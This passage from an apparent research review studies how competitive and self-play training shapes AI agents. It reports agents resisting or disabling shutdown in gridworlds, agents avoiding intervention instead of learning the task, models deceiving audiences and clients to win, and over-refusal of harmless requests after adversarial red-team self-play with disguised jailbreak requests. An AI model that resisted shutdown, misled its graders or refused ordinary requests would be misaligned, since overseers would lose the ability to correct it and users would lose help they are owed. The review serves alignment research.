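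Treating takeovers as punishment carries a different risk, which is that an agent can learn to avoid them without learning the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents whose only feedback is an emergency stop. Such an agent tries to minimize the average of φ(s, a), the probability that the supervisor stops it when it takes action a in state s.

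An agent trained only to avoid being stopped will learn the task if the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, because only the best policy then avoids being stopped. But if she steps in only occasionally, many bad policies avoid it too. In one experiment, a simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. The lander could avoid this by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and an agent trained only to avoid stops stayed in the air.

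Pronovost and colleagues fixed this by starting from a policy, π₀, that already knew something about the task. At each step their agent receives

−φ(s, a) − ω D(π ‖ π₀)

where D again measures divergence, here from the original policy, and ω is its weight. With this objective, the lander learned to land. The fix depends on π₀ containing useful knowledge. When the researchers built a π₀ purely from the stop signal, it landed successfully almost half the time, and further training made no meaningful difference.

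The lander that stays in the air has learned to remain where its supervisor doesn't interfere. A self-play agent might do the same if it saw her as an opponent, but the lander was rewarded for avoiding her.

### Removing the reason to resist

Language models have sometimes resisted being updated or shut down, as Hudson notes, and simple penalties for resisting can make the problem worse. In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. With no penalty, the agent does best by refusing the request. If its developers forbid refusals, it does best by pressing the button first. If they reward it for accepting, it does best by returning to the tile to trigger more requests.

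Hudson's solution scores each action as if the agent would refuse every shutdown, then adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting one. For example, an agent might earn 10 by going straight to its target and refusing to shut down, 9 by pressing the button first, and 5 by going straight there and accepting shutdown, since it would often be shut down on the way.

| | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
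| **Go straight there, refuse shutdown** | 10 | 10 |
| **Press the button first, accept shutdown** | 9 | 9 + δ |
| **Go straight there, accept shutdown** | 5 | 10 + δ |

The last option now scores highest. The agent must also judge each action only by its immediate score. Otherwise, it would still have an incentive to survive to collect later rewards. Hudson reports that the method produced the intended behaviour in gridworlds.

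The new score excludes the consequences of a shutdown, so in theory an agent would accept one even from a person it expected to be hostile. The method is less effective against spite, because an agent whose original goal included frustrating the supervisor would let her switch it off but could keep obstructing her until she did.

An agent can also learn to invite correction. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and an overseer chooses whether to trust or check. The overseer can change the agent's action only if the agent asks and the overseer checks. Both receive the same reward, which falls by 50 for an unsafe action and by 0.1 each time the agent asks or the overseer checks.

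In a gridworld experiment, an agent learned a route before the researchers placed lava across it. The overseer, a second learning program, didn't know the way to the goal and corrected the agent with random moves that avoided the lava. Even so, the rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the agent and overseer learned to limit asking and checking to about 28% of steps. In another experiment, language models played both roles.

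Overman and Bayati prove that when the human and the agent share a reward, an agent that gains by acting without asking can't make the human worse off. The guarantee weakens as their rewards diverge. If each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ at every step, the human's loss may be as large as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that is 40, nearly the penalty for stepping into the lava. The guarantee doesn't apply to a zero-sum game, because the players have no shared reward.

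## Does competitive training change how language models treat others outside the game?

Habits learned in competitive games could spread to other situations more easily in a language model than in a Go program. A language model receives a game's rules, an opponent's bluff and a supervisor's instruction all as text, whereas a Go program can respond to people only through moves on a board. Developers also train language models on competitive games, usually to improve their reasoning, and then use them for unrelated work.

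Competitive training could change a model in three ways that are easy to confuse. The model could become more skilful and achieve its aims more often. It could become more selfish, meaning that w, the weight it puts on other people's rewards, falls towards zero. Or it could become hostile and treat others as opponents, through spite (w below zero) or hostile prediction.

### Games as practice for mathematics

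In the best-known experiment, SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues trained several models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. They told each model in its instructions which side it was playing.

After each game, training makes a player's words more or less likely in proportion to the player's result minus a running average of results for that game and side. Subtracting the average matters because moving first is an advantage in noughts and crosses, so a win from that side is less informative. When the researchers didn't subtract it, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

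Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, went from an average of 34.0% to 44.5% on eight reasoning benchmarks, although the games contained no benchmark questions. Training the same model to copy 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Some models with more previous training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, went from 23.9% to 25.9%.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in game records and mathematics solutions to find out what had carried over. Late in training, 72% of the game records and 71% of the solutions showed the model working through separate cases, while 35% and 45% showed it looking for patterns. In one poker game, the pattern was that the other player seemed to have strong cards or to bluff consistently, and the model considered exploiting this. In a mathematics problem, the pattern was that the sum of three consecutive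 whole numbers is always divisible by 3. The poker reasoning includes a model of the opponent, but the language model could carry a habit of looking for patterns into mathematics without carrying over any view of other players.

These are all gains in skill. Liu and colleagues evaluated the models on reasoning benchmarks and games, and didn't measure honesty, cooperation or safety. In one of the games, Truth and Deception, the trained model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%. This measures skill at the game and doesn't show whether the model would lie outside it. A model trained only on noughts and crosses, which involves no lying, also won 79.9% of its Truth and Deception games.

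Of the three games, negotiation is the most likely to teach a model a bad lesson. SPIRAL scores it as zero-sum, though both sides can gain in most real bargaining. A model could learn that any deal the other side likes must be bad for its own side, which is an extreme form of the mistake that Macé and colleagues describe in human negotiators. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to many more games. A language model writes new games within fixed templates whose code guarantees that one side's gain is the other's loss. A second model programs each game from the same description, and the researchers reject any game whose two versions produce different outcomes. This gave them 336 variants in 29 families.

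Qwen3-4B-Base first learned to copy a larger model's self-play and then trained through its own self-play. Its average on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after copying and to 64.9% after self-play. Copying games from only the three SPIRAL families gave 60.6%, and copying the same teacher's answers to ordinary reasoning problems gave 60.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating a stronger model, and games beyond those three families added about two points.

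The variety of games matters for the models' motives because varied training favours habits that work in every game. In all 336 variants, an agent does well by treating the other player's gain as its own loss. The mixture has no cooperative game, where that habit would fail. These models would therefore be good subjects for a test of hostility, but Li and colleagues report only reasoning results. Apart from studies of training in which a model attacks and defends its own safeguards, no known study tests a language model's safety or obedience after zero-sum self-play.

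### Poker players in a team

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained four copies of Qwen3-4B by self-play: one on noughts and crosses, one on Kuhn poker, one on a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, and one, the generalist, on all three.

The researchers then used each model in two systems that answer mathematics and science questions. In the debate system, models propose and criticise answers over several rounds, with one side assigned to oppose the other. In the collaborative system, an assistant and a second agent work on each question together. The table shows average scores across seven benchmarks.

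| Training | Working alone | Debate | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None beyond the original model** | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| **Noughts and crosses** | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| **Kuhn poker** | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| **Small Hanabi** | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| **All three games** | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for collaboration. Both competitive models scored higher in debate than the model trained on Hanabi, a cooperative game, which fits this conclusion. But the Hanabi model did no better than the poker model on collaboration, where both averaged 81.54.

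The noughts-and-crosses model scored 1.4 points less than the Hanabi model in collaboration, averaged over seven benchmarks, but four questions account for more than the whole gap. Two of the benchmarks are short mathematics exams, AIME with 30 questions and AMC with 40, and the Hanabi model's scores correspond to two more correct answers on each. Those four answers add about 1.7 points to its average.

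The results show more clearly that every kind of game training raised both averages. Training on poker, where players gain only at each other's expense, improved the collaborative score by 2.4 points. Competitive training also helped in cooperative play. The model trained on noughts and crosses got better at small Hanabi without practising it, scoring 50.5, compared with 55.6 for the model trained on small Hanabi.

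This is some evidence against strong hostility, because a model that wanted its partners to fail would have lowered the team's score. It doesn't rule out selfishness or mild spite, because everyone in the collaborative system benefits from a correct answer, so an agent with any w above −1 would try to find one.

Yuan and colleagues also examined why the debate system failed on a set of difficult science questions. With the generalist model, failures such as ignoring another agent or drifting off the task fell by 11.5%, while formatting errors and similar faults fell by about 7%. But the generalist had also played Hanabi, a cooperative game, so its closer attention to other agents may not come from competition.

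In one debate, the model trained on noughts and crosses reasoned that, as the "negative side assistant", it should find an alternative answer and convince the judge. It opposed the other debater because the system had assigned it that role. Agents in team games seem to classify people by team labels in a similar way. If language models do the same, introducing someone as a supervisor in the prompt might be enough to stop habits learned in the game from affecting how the model treats that person, but one selected example is weak evidence for this.

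The researchers have released their models, so others could run the missing test of hostility with little effort. They could have the poker and Hanabi models each choose between 3 points for both parties and 2 points for itself with none for the other party. The other party could be a teammate, a stranger or a supervisor who has just told the model to stop work. If the poker model tended to give up a point to leave the supervisor with nothing and the Hanabi model did not, competitive training would be a plausible cause.

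### Winning over an audience

In a market, customers usually decide who wins, rather than rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how training a model to win over the people who choose the winner affects its honesty. They used two models with about 8 billion parameters each, one Qwen and one Llama.

The model wrote two sales pitches for the same product. GPT-4o mini played 20 simulated customers, who explained their thoughts and chose between the pitches. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. They did the same with campaign statements for simulated voters and news posts for simulated social media users.

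A second method also taught the model to predict what the audience thought. It minimises

−log π(m) − λ Σᵢ log π(tᵢ)

where π is the probability the model gives to a text, m is the winning message together with the reasoning behind it, tᵢ is what audience member i thought, and λ sets how much those predictions count. This builds a model of the audience directly into the training. The table shows how often GPT-4o flagged messages for each problem before and after training with this method.

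| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Misrepresenting a product** | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| **Populist language in campaigns** | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| **Disinformation in campaigns** | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| **Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media** | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| **Disinformation on social media** | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

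El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, but most of the absolute changes are small. Their most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The changes occurred even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source article gave at least 78.

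The models became more persuasive. When real people compared sales pitches Llama wrote before and after training, they preferred the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56.2%).

However, deception and success didn't always rise together. Llama's social media posts became more popular with the simulated users while containing less disinformation. The simpler training method raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43% but barely improved its sales pitches, which customers preferred to the untrained model's only 50.08% of the time.

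The study measures honesty towards the audience, but only within the kind of task the model trained on. Although the test used new products, the model still had to sell them. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry. Both competing messages came from the same model, so the training amounts to rewarding whichever message the audience likes better, which a company with no competitors could also do.

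This makes the result more relevant to overseers in one respect, because the model misled the people whose judgement determined its training. An overseer who grades a model's work is in the customer's position, not a rival's. A model may deceive her simply to get a good grade, without intending to harm her or believing that she is against it.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two agents bid against each other for contracts from a client who couldn't see their true abilities. Each agent could revise its own written instructions after a session, but the weights of the underlying models stayed fixed. When agents had permission to deceive, one model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, won 12% of contracts before the revision and 56% after it, and made false claims more often.

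But these agents were dishonest before they had learned anything from competing. In the simplest version of the experiment, which gave no permission to deceive, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. A prompt to win a contract was enough to make them lie, so the experiment shows agents refining something they already did. Ying and colleagues also found that deceptive strategies carried over to new bidding tasks better than honest ones, but those tasks were also competitive.

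Competition could instead make the agents being persuaded too suspicious. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) simulates a simplified New York in which one group of agents tries to reach its destinations and another tries to talk them into taking routes lined with billboards. The agents' identities are hidden, and both groups learn over repeated rounds. The travellers learned to be somewhat selective about whom they trusted but remained highly vulnerable to persuasion. Repeatedly facing deceivers didn't make them reject everyone's advice, as strongly guarded agents would.

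### Greed in social dilemmas

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) measured selfishness more directly in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Models from several families played against themselves in three mixed-motive games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded each player for its own score. In all three games, the models ended up playing greedily, including some that had cooperated at first.

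In Trust-and-Split, one of the games, two players divide ten coins over several rounds. Each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange one message each and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

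The trained models settled on an average of 27.5 points each per round, which is what players average when both ask for all ten. Each then gets five, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, and each holds the winning hand half the time on average. If the player with the losing hand asked for nothing, the other would get 100 points, and each would average 50.

The models trained against copies of themselves told each other their hands honestly and then asked for every coin. They had little reason to lie, because a greedy copy would have asked for all the coins anyway. But when the researchers trained a model against a fixed partner, GPT-OSS-120B with little time to reason, it learned that lying could win it more coins. When it held scissors against rock, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that its partner should therefore ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B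 accepted such claims.

Let w be the value a player places on another player's point, relative to one of its own. Suppose a player with the losing hand expects the other to ask for all ten coins. The round is worth 5 + 50w to it if it also asks for ten, and 100w if it asks for none. In a single round, asking for ten is better whenever w is below 0.1. The models were greedy, so they behaved as if another player's point was worth less than a tenth of their own.

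We can't tell from the game how much less the trained models value the other player's payoff. A self-interested player (w = 0) and a spiteful one (w = −1) would both ask for all ten coins. So would a guarded player, because asking for all ten guarantees at least five whatever the other player does. Piche and colleagues therefore show that training made the models greedy, but not that it made them hostile.

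Rewarding both players for their combined score made them play generously, and two such models averaged 49.9 points when paired. But when one of them played a greedy model, the greedy model exploited it. To prevent this, the researchers adapted Advantage Alignment, which trains an agent to return good treatment and withdraw help after bad treatment.

The method uses advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. Let A₁(t) be the agent's own advantage from its action at step t, and A₂(t) the other player's. Instead of reinforcing the action by A₁(t) alone, training uses

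A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)

The sum covers all earlier steps k, and the discount γ gives recent steps more weight, so the sum is positive if the agent has recently done well. The coefficient β sets the strength of the added term.

Suppose a generous action lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, and βγ is 0.5. If the agent's recent record adds up to 2, the result is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, and training encourages the action. If the record adds up to −2, the result is −4, and training discourages it. The table shows the average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

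| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy with greedy** | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Generous with greedy** | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment with its own kind** | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment with greedy** | 26.2 | 30.0 |

When the researchers trained a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because it couldn't gain by doing anything else. But the method isn't fully reliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a model from another family broke down and produced malformed text.

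Reciprocity may also suit a business partner better than a supervisor, because an agent that mistakes a correction for a betrayal could retaliate, as it could with a grim trigger strategy. The experiments did not include a supervisor.

### Cooperation between selfish agents

Multi-agent training doesn't always make agents selfish. In an experiment by Weis and colleagues, agents that had to work out the habits of varied opponents learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though each earned only its own reward. The agents were small networks trained from scratch, not language models.

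1. They trained an agent against the simple programs alone, which taught it to adapt to its opponent during a game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion. It behaved in a way that made cooperating the adaptable agent's best reply, while keeping a larger share of the reward for itself.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both gradually became more cooperative.

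In the full experiment, the agents faced these pressures at the same time. The varied programs kept them adaptable, which left them open to pressure from each other.

An agent can therefore cooperate reliably without caring about its partner. That is reassuring for anyone who plays repeatedly with it, but less so for an overseer. The cooperation depended on each side being able to make the other worse off, and the agent might not cooperate with someone whose response had no effect on its reward.

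### Differences that competition may not explain

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found no tendency for the models that competed best to cooperate least. We would expect that tendency if competitive skill made models selfish. The models behaved much alike in competitive games, scoring between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

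Models with a high overall rate could still behave very differently. The table shows three of them in repeated games of ten rounds, with the number of rounds announced in advance.

| Model | Cooperation overall | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | About 56% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
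| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

The last round is informative because the other player can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated while retaliation was possible and always defected in the last round, as a self-interested player would. Claude Opus 4.6 usually kept cooperating, although Affonso notes that it may not have reasoned about the end of the game. Self-interest could also explain GPT-5 Nano's seemingly cold play, because defecting earns more in any single round whatever the other player does. All of these results can be explained without assuming that a model wanted the other player to lose.

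Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how developers train their models, because models from the same developer often behaved alike. Training can also raise or lower cooperation over time. The cooperation rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's fast models. However, the study compares finished models and has no information about how much competition each one met in training, so it can't show whether competition caused any of these differences. The most advanced models also completed only one trial in each condition, so their individual figures are less precise.

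Training that involves no other players can change how a model plays against them. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) reports that a model trained on textbook economics problems then played interactive games more as game theory recommends. The paper suggests that rewarding correct answers taught the model to reject any move that is worse than another no matter what happens next. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, that habit leads to confessing, so training on textbook problems could teach a model to defect.

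Ordinary training has a similar effect on a larger scale. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of models at three stages: a base model trained only to predict text, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a final version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played social dilemmas with one another for 200 rounds.

In one of these games, one volunteer can take a small loss to give everyone a benefit. When the loss was smallest and players could see the last 40 rounds, base models volunteered 80.6% of the time, the fine-tuned versions 51.9% and the final versions 46.0%. Across six games, showing players 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 in the fine-tuned versions and 11 in the final ones.

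A model that cooperates less after self-play may have changed for reasons unrelated to its opponents. It is fairer to compare it with a model that had the same amount of non-competitive training, because a comparison with its base model isn't enough to show that competition was responsible. In *COOPSHIFT*, most of the added sensitivity to a longer history appeared after fine-tuning on example responses, when the models had only learned to imitate good answers.

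## Does training against simulated attackers make language models treat ordinary users as attackers?

Developers also use self-play to make language models harder to misuse. One copy of a model writes requests designed to draw out harmful answers, another copy responds, and each earns reward by beating the other. The attacking copy writes as a user would, unlike an opponent in a board or card game, but most real users mean no harm. If a model came to see users as opponents, it should start refusing harmless requests. Researchers routinely measure this behavior, called over-refusal, so this training gives an unusually direct test of whether habits formed against an opponent spread to people.

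### One model on both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, which trains a single model as both attacker and defender.

1. The training program picks a seed request from a set of 26,000. Half are harmful, and half are harmless requests that resemble them.
2. For half of the seeds, the model plays the attacker and rewrites the request. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent, or a harmless one look suspicious, without changing what the request asks for. The other seeds go straight to step 3.
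3. The model plays the defender and answers. Its instructions present the request as a user's question and don't mention a game.
4. A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
5. The program works out a reward for each role and updates the one set of weights that both roles share.

In both roles, the model reasons in private text before it writes, and the other role never sees this text.

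Team labels could keep a model from carrying competitive habits outside a game, but they can't do this in Self-RedTeam, because the defender's opponent in training has the same label as a real person does afterwards.

The defender gains a if its answer is harmless and loses a if it is harmful. It also gains b if it was right to refuse or comply and loses b if it was wrong. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The table shows the defender's reward when a and b are both 1, assuming that complying with a harmful request produces a harmful answer.

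| | Defender refuses | Defender complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | 2 | −2 |
| **Harmless request** | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the defender thinks a request is harmful with probability p. Refusing is then worth 2p on average and complying is worth 2 − 4p, so it should refuse whenever p is above 1/3. For other values of a and b, the threshold is

b / (a + 2b)

If b is zero, the threshold is zero, and the defender does best by refusing everything that carries any risk. Raising b moves the threshold towards 1/2 but never past it. The term for correct refusals therefore does the most to limit over-refusal, but it works only if training includes harmless requests, so the attacker gets an additional reward for preserving the intent of its seed, which keeps the mix of harmful and harmless requests balanced.

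Safety Self-Play, the system in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also trains one model in both roles but leaves out both safeguards. It uses only harmful goals and scores the defender only on safety, so a defender that always refused would get full marks. The trained models refused 24–25% of the safe requests in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, compared with 28–36% for the four other defences tested. The paper gives no figure for the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much of the refusal came from self-play.

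### A guarantee that constant refusal would satisfy

Liu and colleagues prove that if Self-RedTeam's game reaches an equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every possible request. The proof uses a simplified reward, which is −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal and at least 0 for any other safe answer. If the equilibrium defender answered some request unsafely, an attacker could reduce its reward to −1 by sending only that request. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's reward at equilibrium would be −1. But the defender could then raise its reward to 0 by refusing everything, so this wouldn't be an equilibrium.

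This is close to the reasoning behind the minimax theorem, with constant refusal as the strategy that guarantees the defender a minimum payoff. The result covers only what the reward model counts as safe, and Liu and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee training will reach an equilibrium.

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) points out that a defender that always refuses can be part of an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only requests for which no answer scores above 0. The defender can't improve on refusing, and the attacker can't push an always-refusing defender's score below 0, so neither gains by changing strategy. The opposite extreme is an "oracle" that handles every harmful request safely and gives the best possible answer to every other request. Both defenders satisfy the guarantee, so a developer can't tell from reaching an equilibrium whether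 the model is useful.

The objection applies to the simplified reward in the proof. In the reward that Self-RedTeam uses, the defender loses points for refusing a harmless request, so constant refusal stops being its best strategy once it can recognise enough of the harmless requests. But if the attacker's disguises were perfect, every request would look equally likely to be harmful. With half of them harmful, p would be 1/2, which is above the threshold for any positive a, and the defender would do best to refuse them all. Over-refusal in this game therefore depends heavily on how well the defender can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

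### What happened to harmless requests

Liu and colleagues trained five models and tested them on harmful and harmless requests. The harmless requests came from two sets, WildJailbreak and XSTest. Those from WildJailbreak are written like jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. Those from XSTest are plain questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The table shows the results before and after training.

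| Model | Disguised harmful requests that drew a harmful answer | Harmless requests built like attacks that the model answered | Harmless requests with alarming words that the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 87.2% → 89.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 95.6% → 96.3% |
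| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B with its safeguards removed** | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 98.8% → 92.0% |

The four models that already had safety training became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks, but slightly less likely to refuse plain questions with alarming words. If they had come to distrust users in general, both kinds of refusal should have risen. Both rose in the fifth model, but it had refused almost nothing before, so any safety training would probably have had a similar effect.

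A fairer test of the opponent's influence compares self-play with training on the same seed requests without an attacker to rewrite them. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison on all five models, both with and without added examples of ordinary helpful answers for the model to imitate. In all ten pairs, the self-play model answered fewer of the harmless requests built like attacks, by 0.5 to 10 percentage points. On the plain questions, the two models' answer rates never differed by more than 1.7 points, or about four questions out of 250.

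The simulated attacker seems to have made the models warier, but mainly of requests that resemble its own. The comparison can't show whether competition was responsible, because self-play also exposed the models to many more disguised requests, and a fixed collection of disguises might have had the same effect. Self-play also reduced harmful answers. Without the supplement, it cut Llama's rate of harmful answers to disguised requests to 14.0%, compared with 34.5% for training without an attacker, while the share of harmless lookalikes Llama answered fell from 95.2% to 85.2%.

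The most extreme case was Llama trained by self-play without private reasoning. It answered 98.5% of the plain questions but only 52.8% of the harmless requests built like attacks. With private reasoning, Llama answered 85.2% of those attack-like requests. A model that has to respond immediately may rely more on a request's form, although private reasoning made little consistent difference to the Qwen models.

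Answer quality in ordinary conversation also fell, but self-play didn't cause the drop. Judges preferred Qwen2.5-14B's answers to GPT-4o's 36.9% of the time before training and 21.0% after self-play without the supplement. Training without an attacker lowered the figure almost as much, to 22.5%. With the supplement, the self-play model reached 38.1%.

### Is the game zero-sum at all?

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the attacker's and defender's goals aren't exact opposites. If the attacker earned whatever the defender lost, it could win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor safe. The defender would then practise resisting nonsense instead of recognising harm.

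Their system, AdvGame, swaps the goals instead of reversing the reward. The attacker's goal is to make the defender comply when the seed is harmful and deflect, by giving a safe reply on a related subject, when it is harmless. The defender has the opposite goal in each case. The attacker can therefore succeed only by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. AdvGame also trains the attacker and defender as separate models, and a judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time.

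La Malfa and colleagues keep the zero-sum game but also separate the roles. Their method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains two small add-ons, one for attack and one for defence. They argue that shared weights weaken the contest. If J_A and J_D are the attacker's and defender's expected rewards, a training step of size η that improves the defender changes the attacker's reward by approximately

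η ∇J_A · ∇J_D

The product compares the directions in which training each role would change the weights. Unless it is zero, every training update for the defender also changes the attacker. If each role has a separate add-on, training the defender doesn't change the attacker's weights.

La Malfa and colleagues tested how much this interference between the roles matters by giving attackers from both methods 100 harmful requests to disguise. Against the original 3B and 7B Qwen models, Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 18% and 9% of the time, and the separately trained attackers 35% and 24%. When each method's attackers faced the other's defenders, Self-RedTeam's succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes, and the separately trained ones 17% and 18%. Separation may not be the only reason for the difference, since Self-RedTeam changes all of a model's weights and the add-ons used in separate training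 change very few. The separately trained attackers also wrote requests about three to four times as long.

All three methods include harmless seeds and reward the defender for answering them. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B answered harmless requests in each team's tests.

| Tested by | Version of the model | Built like attacks | With alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liu and colleagues** | Original | 99.2% | 94.8% |
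| | Self-RedTeam | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| **La Malfa and colleagues** | Original | 99.2% | 91.2% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 99.2% | 88.8% |
| | Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play | 98.8% | 88.4% or 91.5% |
| **Paulus and colleagues** | Original | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| | AdvGame | 94.4% | 81.2% |

Different teams' results for the same original model on the same plain questions differ by more than 12 points, far more than any training method changed them. The teams also disagree on whether Self-RedTeam raised or lowered the score. La Malfa and colleagues report two different values for their own method, one slightly worse than Self-RedTeam and one better, so their claim that separate roles reduce over-refusal has little support at this size.

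Compared with Self-RedTeam, AdvGame refused more of the harmless requests that looked harmful, but it also stopped more disguised harmful requests, which succeeded 8.5% of the time against it and 41.1% against Self-RedTeam. The extra refusals of harmless requests may be a side effect of stopping more real attacks.

Llama was more prone to this problem. In tests by Paulus and colleagues, the original model answered 98.8% of the harmless requests that look dangerous, AdvGame 69.9%, and a Self-RedTeam model they had trained themselves 72.8%. Yet AdvGame answered more of the plain questions than the original, 88.0% compared with 84.4%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that Llama is a weaker attacker and seldom writes harmless requests that look dangerous, so the defender trains on too few of them. If so, an attacker better at writing such requests would reduce some of the over-refusal.

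### Does playing the attacker leave a mark?

A model that has practised disguising harmful requests might come to suspect that any request is disguised. No known study tests this directly. The nearest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that uses scores instead of paired comparisons. Paulus and colleagues describe this version as the closest of their methods to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its separate models and swapped goals. AdvGame's defender never plays the attacker, so if playing that role breeds suspicion, it should be less suspicious than Self-RedTeam's.

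AdvGame answered fewer of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones than Self-RedTeam did (93.6% vs. 98.4% on Qwen, and 45.6% vs. 72.8% on Llama). It answered more of the plain questions, by 2.4 points on Qwen and 5.2 on Llama. These mixed results give no clear sign that playing the attacker makes a model suspicious, though the scored version of AdvGame also trained unstably.

Llama did carry a habit of refusing into the attacker role. Liu and colleagues found that, as the attacker, it refused to write 25.3% of the requests in their sample. The version without safeguards refused 7.2%, and the Qwen models at most 0.11%. One Llama attacker even declined to reword a harmless question about Cambodian history. Liu and colleagues attribute these refusals to the original Llama's readiness to refuse, which the attacker inherits through the shared weights. They also tested two models as defenders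 on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The model whose attacker refused answered 80.8% of them, and the model whose attacker didn't refuse answered 84.4%. Models from the same training method typically varied by about 7 points, so the difference may be chance.

The trained model also keeps its skill at attacking. Paulus and colleagues assert, without testing it, that any model able to write harmful attacks when prompted must be unsafe as a defender. Self-RedTeam's models became safer when responding to ordinary requests, which counts against the strongest reading of this claim. But someone could still use the attacker's instructions to make the model write attacks. Liu and colleagues recommend blocking those instructions, screening the model's inputs and outputs with a safety classifier, and restricting who can download it. A model could pose this risk of misuse without regarding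 anyone as an opponent.

### Caution, suspicion and correction

A model may refuse more often because it overestimates the chance that a request is harmful, which would be a form of hostile prediction. For example, it might give an innocent question a 50% chance of being an attack. Or it may estimate the chance correctly but refuse at a lower threshold, such as when it gives the same question a 2% chance and still refuses. This is closer to guarded play. Refusal rates can't distinguish between these causes, but a probe for the model's estimate might.

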